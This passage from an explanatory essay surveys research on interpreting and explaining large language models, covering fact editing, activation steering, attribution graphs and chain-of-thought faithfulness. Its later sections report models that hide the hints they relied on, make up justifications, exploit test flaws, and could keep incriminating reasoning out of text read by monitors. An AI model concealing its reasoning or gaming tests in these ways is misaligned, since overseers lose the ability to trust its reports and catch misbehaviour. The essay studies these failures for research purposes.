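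In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the manual approach on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied multiple-choice questions, where a model has to work out the right answer and then give its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26 per cent when it had to give the letter, which is about chance, but 32 per cent when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. The large version scored 68 per cent on letters, so it had learned to match answers to their letters, a step the smaller one lacked.

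Patching worked on the large model, and the researchers used it to find 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 blocks of neurons) that accounted for most of the model's ability to pick the right letter. Some of the heads take information from the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's score.

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads used a general feature such as "second item in a list". They tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters. A simplified version of the heads, based on that explanation, then recovered only a third to a half of the expected performance. The explanation was therefore only partly right, because the heads also depended on the particular letters. The researchers called their results noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the work labour-intensive. They also left out how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, the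 part that matters most for correcting wrong answers.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did study where a model keeps its facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and gives "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token and layer:

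$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, neurons in the middle layers contributed much more than attention did.

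Meng and colleagues then developed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single matrix in one of these layers. The matrix, $W$, turns the neurons' activations into numbers that the layer adds to a token's list. ROME treats it as a kind of lookup table. The activations for the subject are the key, $k$, and the output is the value, $v$. To replace "Seattle" with "Paris", a program first searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

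$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, limits how much the outputs for other keys change.

Suppose there are only two neurons and two outputs, one favouring "Seattle" and the other "Paris", and $C$ has no effect. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the old output is (2, 0), and the new output should be (0, 2). ROME therefore adds −2 and 2 to the first column of $W$. A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old output. But for a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), the "Seattle" output falls by 1.2 and the "Paris" output rises by 1.2, so the edit partly applies to that landmark too.

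The researchers measured this spillover with a dataset of false facts, which they called CounterFact. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when reworded | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

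Editing a fact with ROME altered what the model wrote about similar subjects much less than ordinary training did. After an edit that made the model describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor, it wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models still invent plausible facts. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing what a model writes about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question asking for Seattle's best-known landmark.

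A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested MEMIT and two other editors, PMET and AlphaEdit. It describes ROME and its derivatives as relying on causal tracing to locate facts, though by then there was good evidence that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit.

### The right place to look and the right place to edit

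If causal tracing shows which layer of a model stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there.

At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

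ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which may have left little variation to explain. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But the result also held for reworded prompts, for spillover to similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where the location might be expected to matter more. Even in the most favourable case, which used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing, the tracing effect explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

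Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add, because all the layers add to the same running list of numbers. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the information is, but it doesn't show where a change would work best. A successful edit also doesn't confirm the explanation that inspired it.

A bigger limitation for users is that whoever edits the model must already know which fact is wrong and what should replace it. Edited models also often failed on questions that required a further step of reasoning from the new fact. ROME could not have prevented ChatGPT from inventing the "Varghese" case, since nobody knew in advance that it would. Preventing such errors would require making the model more truthful in general.

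### Pushing a model towards the truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make such a change to LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using only the head's output. The best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while LLaMA's answers were true less than a third of the time. The comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because a random guess between true and false is right half the time, and writing a true answer is harder than recognising one. Still, LLaMA's activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

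The researchers chose the 48 heads with the best probes. For each, they computed the average output for true answers and for false ones, and took the direction from the false average to the true one. While LLaMA wrote an answer, they added a shift in this direction at every token:

$x' = x + \alpha \sigma \theta$

Here $x$ is the head's output, $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They used a strength of 15, which pushes each head's output fifteen standard deviations along the direction, far outside the range the model normally produces.

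The main score on TruthfulQA multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". These are the results for LLaMA-7B, with each method using 5 per cent of the questions:

| Method | True × informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Further training on true answers | 36.1 | 47.1 |
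| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Examples and intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 |

Putting a few examples in the prompt beat the intervention on the main, combined score, although using both methods together did best. The much-quoted rise from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent is also on that score, but it is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

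Strengthening the intervention made the answer "I have no comment" more common. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but judging by the scores, informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. The intervention also made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its error rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by roughly a quarter.

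The gains were smaller on questions from other sources. On real Google queries, LLaMA ranked the true answer above a plausible false one 51.3 per cent of the time, up from 46.6 per cent. On trivia questions, the figure rose from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent. These gains are encouraging because the researchers had not adjusted the method for these tests. But avoiding common misconceptions is a different skill from declining to invent a court case, and Li and colleagues did not claim that their method was nearly enough to ensure truthful answers.

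Four months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues turned this kind of work into a general programme in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They argued that circuits take too much work to find and probably can't explain a whole model, since models often keep working after researchers remove entire layers. They proposed starting with a concept such as honesty and looking for its pattern across many neurons.

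The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* divides representation engineering into reading and control. To read a concept, researchers give the model contrasting inputs, record the activations, and find a direction that captures the difference. For honesty, they can tell the model to answer truthfully in one prompt and to lie in another. To control the model, they use that direction to change its activations.

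Zou and colleagues reported that their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points without labels showing which answers were true. This figure measures accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the combined scores in the table. Zou and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest model's output matches what the model represents as true, which may be false. If a model has learned a misconception from its training data, pushing it towards honesty could make it repeat the misconception more reliably.

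### When the wrong pathway gives the right result

An intervention can change a model's answer by a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later part of the model uses it. Raising the second would change the answer, but it is always 0. Copying either number from a true statement to a false one has no effect on the answer. Now suppose an experimenter copies their sum, $a + b$, and leaves their difference, $a - b$, unchanged.

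| Activations | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False statement | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| False statement with the sum copied | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes. The experimenter seems to have found the direction for truth, but that direction combines a number that doesn't affect the answer with one that normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant pathway. They argue that researchers can still use patching but need further tests, because a changed answer is not enough evidence.

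The same doubt applies to Inference-Time Intervention, particularly with such large shifts. Shifting along a random direction raised LLaMA's combined score by less than one point, so the choice of direction clearly matters, but this doesn't show that LLaMA normally uses the chosen direction to decide what to write. The probe direction that best separated true from false also worked less well for steering than the simple difference between averages, scoring 34.8 against 42.3 per cent. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand the mechanism.

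A benchmark tests only some situations, and if an intervention works through an artificial pathway, there is little reason to expect the same result in others. The pathway can therefore matter even to someone who only wants fewer false answers.

### Tracing a whole answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace the steps behind a single answer, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They recorded these contributions in an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as lines. To check a graph, they suppressed or strengthened some of its features in the original model.

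When Claude adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two paths. One produces a rough estimate of the total, and the other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a moderately good estimate is enough to pick out 95. A worse estimate should lead to an answer that is off by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105. Researchers can use this kind of explanation to decide which mistakes to look for, but preventing them would be easier with a calculator.

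The explanation of hallucination is more useful for finding a remedy. When someone asks Claude about a person, features that promote a refusal to answer are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress these refusal features, so Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but refuses one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

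The mechanism can also fail when nobody interferes with it. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though Claude could not recall a correct title. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT produced familiar-looking case names for Schwartz, but nobody has traced how it produced them. The experiment with Batkin caused a hallucination instead of correcting one. Making the refusal harder to suppress might prevent some made-up answers, but Claude would then also refuse questions it could have answered.

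Anthropic said that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published cases are successes. Understanding one graph could take hours, even for a short prompt. The graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they don't show why a head took information from one word and not another, which is most of what one would want to know about the Mary and John sentence.

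### Starting from the problem

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team argued that researchers should start with a practical problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try simple methods before complicated ones. Conmy, who had helped to automate the search for circuits, was a co-author.

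The earlier attempts at repair give this argument some support. Putting example answers in the prompt had worked better than steering on LLaMA, and ROME had worked at layers that causal tracing had not identified as the best ones to edit. But the pragmatic approach relies on a measurable task as a proxy for the real problem, and a method can do well on the task without helping much with the problem. The approach may also be poor at finding faults that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers found the refusal features in Claude through the more ambitious kind of work.

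Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's internal features to train it to hallucinate less. Probes first pick out claims in an answer that may be invented. Features related to factuality then provide the reward for reinforcement learning, in place of the human rankings used in RLHF. This trains the model to correct its own text when it is uncertain whether a claim is true. The same features can also guide extra computation while the model is answering.

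Prasad and colleagues' method lets the model leave a sound claim alone and change a doubtful one, because it doesn't depend on a fixed push at every token, as Inference-Time Intervention does. It also doesn't require anyone to know how the false claim arose. But it needs features that track factuality well, because the model will also be rewarded for a false claim that the features mark as sound.

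## Can a model explain itself?

Tracing the steps behind one of Claude's answers could take hours and required access to its parameters. Asking Claude for its reasons took seconds in a chat window, and the same method worked on other models, open or closed. The reply came in ordinary sentences, so nobody had to work out what a neuron stood for. For most people who used ChatGPT in 2023, this was the only kind of explanation available.

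A user can ask a model for its reasons before or after it answers. Reasons given afterwards can't have influenced the answer, because the model had already written it. If the prompt instead tells the model to think step by step, it writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers valued this mainly because it raised accuracy. A chain of thought can shape the answer, because it is part of the text the model processes when it produces the answer. But the model's activations may already favour one option before the reasoning starts, in which case the chain of thought only justifies that option.

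### The answer is always (A)

Prompts for multiple-choice questions often include a few solved examples. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". They then gave the model a new question whose correct answer was a different letter. If the model picked (A) more often than it did with ordinary examples, the pattern had influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that.

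The model's written reasoning essentially never mentioned the order of the options. It gave some other explanation for the answer, so a reader could not have known that the order mattered. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reported a loss of accuracy of 4.7 percentage points in that experiment when the model reasoned before answering. Bowman, who had warned that models' accounts of themselves could mislead, was one of Turpin's co-authors.

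When Radhakrishnan and colleagues reran the test on a model related to Claude 1.3, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. They warn against comparing this figure with the earlier one, because two of their four question sets had only two options per question, and leaving out the questions whose correct answer was (A) halved those sets.

A different nudge had a much larger effect. The researchers added a remark to each question in which the user said they thought a particular wrong option was correct but were curious to hear the model's view. Accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 21.3 percentage points from 86.0 per cent. The researchers never saw the model mention the remark in its reasoning.

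This kind of experiment can show that an explanation omits something that influenced the answer, but not that the explanation is complete, since a model unaffected by the planted pattern may still be influenced by something else. The planted patterns are also artificial, though Turpin and colleagues found a more realistic case in which models gave reasons for answers that were biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

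### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model uses its chain of thought, damaging the chain should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each, and cut each one off after every sentence in turn. After each cut, they made the model answer immediately and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning.

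They summarise the results as the area over a curve:

$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 s(t)\,dt$

Here $s(t)$ is the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction $t$ of its reasoning. If 40 per cent of answers match while the model has seen less than half the reasoning, and all of them match once it has seen more, the area is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. An area of zero would mean that the model could have skipped the reasoning and given the same answers. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

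| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Area when cut short | Area with an added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Continuing a text (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

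For the last column, Lanham and colleagues had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant then continued the reasoning from there. In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The assistant had correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67 per cent. (The correct option was slightly closer to 6.)

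The model clearly used its reasoning on the algebra problems, where the reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of the answers. On three sets of school science questions, reasoning changed fewer than 10 per cent of the answers, and the model got between 82 and 96 per cent of the questions right without it. Reasoning could also change answers without improving them much. On the logic problems it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, though it influenced the answers more than on any other set except algebra.

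A chain of thought might also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, which it could use for something it never writes down. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. The exact wording might also carry a hidden code, but when they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy barely changed. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning's meaning, at least in this model.

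Reasoning had less effect on the answers of more capable models. On seven of the eight sets, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. The researchers found the same pattern in addition problems they created. Larger models relied less on written steps, and every model relied on them less when the sums were easier, probably because a model that can find the answer directly doesn't need the steps. Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need a faithful explanation may have to choose a less capable model, though such a model is more likely to give a wrong answer.

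A model's written reasoning can be a true account of how it reached its answer even if the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut. A model might write that copper is a metal and that metals conduct electricity after computing exactly that internally, and it would then give the same answer without those sentences. The reasoning can also be incomplete even if cutting it changes the answer. A model could choose each step to suit the user's suggestion and then rely entirely on those steps, and it would get an excellent score on this test. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to determine the model's real reasoning.

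### Splitting the question

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to keep models from ignoring their stated reasoning and to keep unstated influences from distorting it. Their method has the model break a question into smaller ones and answer each in a separate conversation. For example, to answer whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model writes two subquestions about when each band formed. It answers 1996 and 2004, then receives both dates along with the original question. If the user has suggested that the answer is "no", the model doesn't see that suggestion when it produces the dates.

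The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 questions. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in a single text.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning (%) | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
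| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

Answering the subquestions separately did best on both measures of faithfulness, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought, or about 30 per cent more wrong answers. The suggestion still had some effect, probably because the model sees the whole question when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the results. Some subquestions also made no sense out of context, and some sets of answers supported more than one option.

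The intermediate method is harder to judge. Mistakes in its reasoning changed the answer three times as often as mistakes in a chain of thought, but the user's suggestion also harmed its answers more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged their measures, since they had no view on which mattered more, and ranked this method as more faithful than a chain of thought. Someone worried mainly about models agreeing with their users would rank the chain of thought higher.

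### Guessing the next answer

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

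To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied:

$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{implied answers that match the model's own}}{\text{questions with an implied answer}}$

If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions, and the model gives the same answer to five of them, precision is about 83 per cent. On a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, GPT-4's precision was 83.9 per cent when it explained itself after answering and 81.1 per cent when it reasoned first. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 76.8 and 77.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning before the answer to be more informative, but found no clear difference.

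Random guessing would give a precision of 50 per cent, which makes the result of about 80 per cent less impressive. People might also have predicted many of the answers without an explanation, by knowing the facts and assuming that GPT-4 did too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares people's predictions with and without the explanation. As a different control, Chen and colleagues made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2 per cent for these explanations and 83.4 per cent for the normal ones, so the content of an explanation did affect the predictions.

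An explanation can be faithful even if it leads to a wrong prediction. GPT-4 may have used the point about pork for the BLT and then not applied it to pork belly. Whether the explanation was faithful matters to a researcher but much less to a user, who has been misled about GPT-4's behaviour either way. Chen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may also give no help with prediction at all, since a model's parameters are perfectly faithful to it but don't help anyone guess its next answer.

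The same study has the most direct evidence that a convincing explanation need not be useful. People rated how plausible the explanations were, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.012 with the explanations' precision. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at 0.388. RLHF rewards answers that people like, so it may make explanations more pleasing without making the model easier to predict.

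### Hints in the margin

In 2023, models wrote a few sentences of reasoning when prompted. Since late 2024, companies have offered reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. The reward usually depends on the final answer, not the reasoning, so training does less to favor reasoning that pleases a reader. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models.

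Models that wrote out their reasoning still often left out the cues they had used. In April 2025, Anthropic published experiments on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured (A). When a model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did so 25 per cent of the time on average, and R1's 39 per cent. Some hints were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. For the group of prompts that included this hint, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

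Chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the reason for the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would mention more of what influenced it. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

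In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often made up a justification instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer. The hint wrongly points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

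The exact percentages may not be reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that R1 mentioned the hint 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's test. It suggests that its hints were more explicit, that R1 may have changed between the tests, and that the model judging the chains of thought used a broader definition of a mention. If such differences can nearly double the figure, it depends as much on the test as on R1. Even in the repeat experiment, though, R1 left out the hint about a quarter of the time.

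Which part of the output people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 0.5 per cent it did the reverse, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither place. Somebody who read everything would have learned of the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, compared with about 33 per cent for somebody who read only the answer. Many commercial products show only a summary of the reasoning, which makes the method less useful for closed models.

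Anthropic concedes that exam questions with hints are contrived, but problems also occur without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes illogical shortcuts in models' reasoning. When researchers showed the models these steps separately, some of the models labelled them illogical.

### Useful without being complete

Anthropic's questions were also easy enough that the models didn't need a chain of thought to answer them, which is the basis of a good reply to this whole line of criticism. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, argues that a chain of thought can be valuable even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. It proposes an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning and flags signs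 of misbehaviour. The monitor only has to notice sentences like "Let's hack", which models have written before exploiting a flaw in a test, and doesn't have to explain every answer.

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the layered design of LLMs. While a model processes a token, information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as part of the text. If a model has 80 layers and needs four of them for each step of a calculation, it can do at most 20 steps in a row before it has to write something. Some of the work on a task that needs 200 successive steps must therefore appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing during pre-training, so by default people can understand what the models write.

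On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, though it may do so from habit. Copying a hint takes very little working memory, so Anthropic's experiments probably measured what models write from habit more than what they write when they need to. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most dangerous things a model could do, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, would need long reasoning. If so, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a better chance of catching these actions than less dangerous ones.

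The argument is weaker than it may seem. A model doing a difficult task has to write out some of its reasoning, but it could write down the harmless parts and keep the incriminating ones in its activations. It could also use words in a sense that nobody else understands. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and inventing a court case probably needs little too, so the argument gives a lawyer in Schwartz's position little reason to trust a chain of thought.

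Developers could also accidentally lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. If they penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning while still misbehaving. Training that rewards only correct answers may, at a large enough scale, cause a model's reasoning to drift away from readable English. Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words, so a monitor has no text to read.

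Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well people can monitor each model and to publish the results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a way to do part of this with few resources. The method scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

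### Macbeth buys a flat

Most of these experiments tested what models mention unprompted. A model might leave out an influence and still be able to describe it when asked. Checking this is difficult because researchers need to know the true influence. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini.

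They made up decisions for 100 characters, many with familiar names. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. The two options always differed in the same five respects, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. The character took the option with the higher score:

$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is how much of it the option has, on a standard scale. To take just two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. A bright flat with high ceilings, with values of 0.9 and 0.8, would score 24. A darker one with low ceilings, with values of 0.5 and 0.1, would score 34, so he takes that one.

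The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per character but never showed it the weights. The model couldn't guess them from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. They then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute, in separate conversations so that it couldn't look back at its choices. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the weights each model reported and those estimated from its choices.

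| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, which is far better than guessing but too weak to rely on for any single attribute. Practice raised that share to around 55 per cent. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. Practice also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

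This is the best evidence here that a model can say something true about how it makes decisions, but it doesn't show that the model does so by introspection. Learning the choices may have had the side effect of making the models tend to describe matching preferences. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. They describe earlier work by Binder and others, who found that trained models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. A model can do this without any insight into what causes its outputs, by working out its answer and then describing it.

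The Jacobian lens experiments suggest a possible limit on how much a model can explain about itself. If Gurnee and colleagues are right about the words that Claude is ready to use, Claude may be able to report what those words represent but little about its more routine processing.

Training a model to report accurately on itself also requires examples where researchers already know the true answer. They could work out from GPT-4o's choices how it weighed light against ceiling height when choosing between flats. They have no comparable way to find out why ChatGPT came up with "Varghese", so they would have to hope that training on flats and refrigerators carried over to case law. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between two options and leave open whether the training helps with other kinds of process.

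## Can better performance take the place of explanation?

If ChatGPT had given Schwartz six real precedents, he would have had no reason to ask how it came up with them. People trust calculators without knowing anything about circuits. Perhaps users of large language models would be just as content with answers that are nearly always right. Accuracy is also much easier to measure than faithfulness, at least when somebody can look up the answer.

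### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than half a century, and the reason is still uncertain. Evidence that patients get better justifies such treatments.

A convincing explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but until then many patients had an operation that was worse for them than the alternatives.

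Human experts are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient draws on years of cases, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods, despite robust evidence to the contrary. If a hospital turns down the more accurate program because nobody can explain it, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis that the program would have avoided.

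The argument that good performance can take the place of explanation is strong, but it only works if somebody has tested the program for the job it will do. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas people ask a chatbot for nearly anything, and the company can change the model overnight. How reliable the program must be also depends on the job. If 95 per cent of a model's citations are real and its errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one fake. At 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent.

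### What a score can miss

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the equipment rather than the patient. Such a network can score well on one hospital's images and fail at another hospital with different machines.

Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The network's predictions were right for patients given the usual care, but using them to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Avoiding that mistake depended on someone noticing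 the difference. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see how much weight asthma had and change it.

Rudin thinks people often don't have to choose between performance and explanation. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can check these rules in seconds. A COMPAS form is much more likely to contain a mistake, because if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

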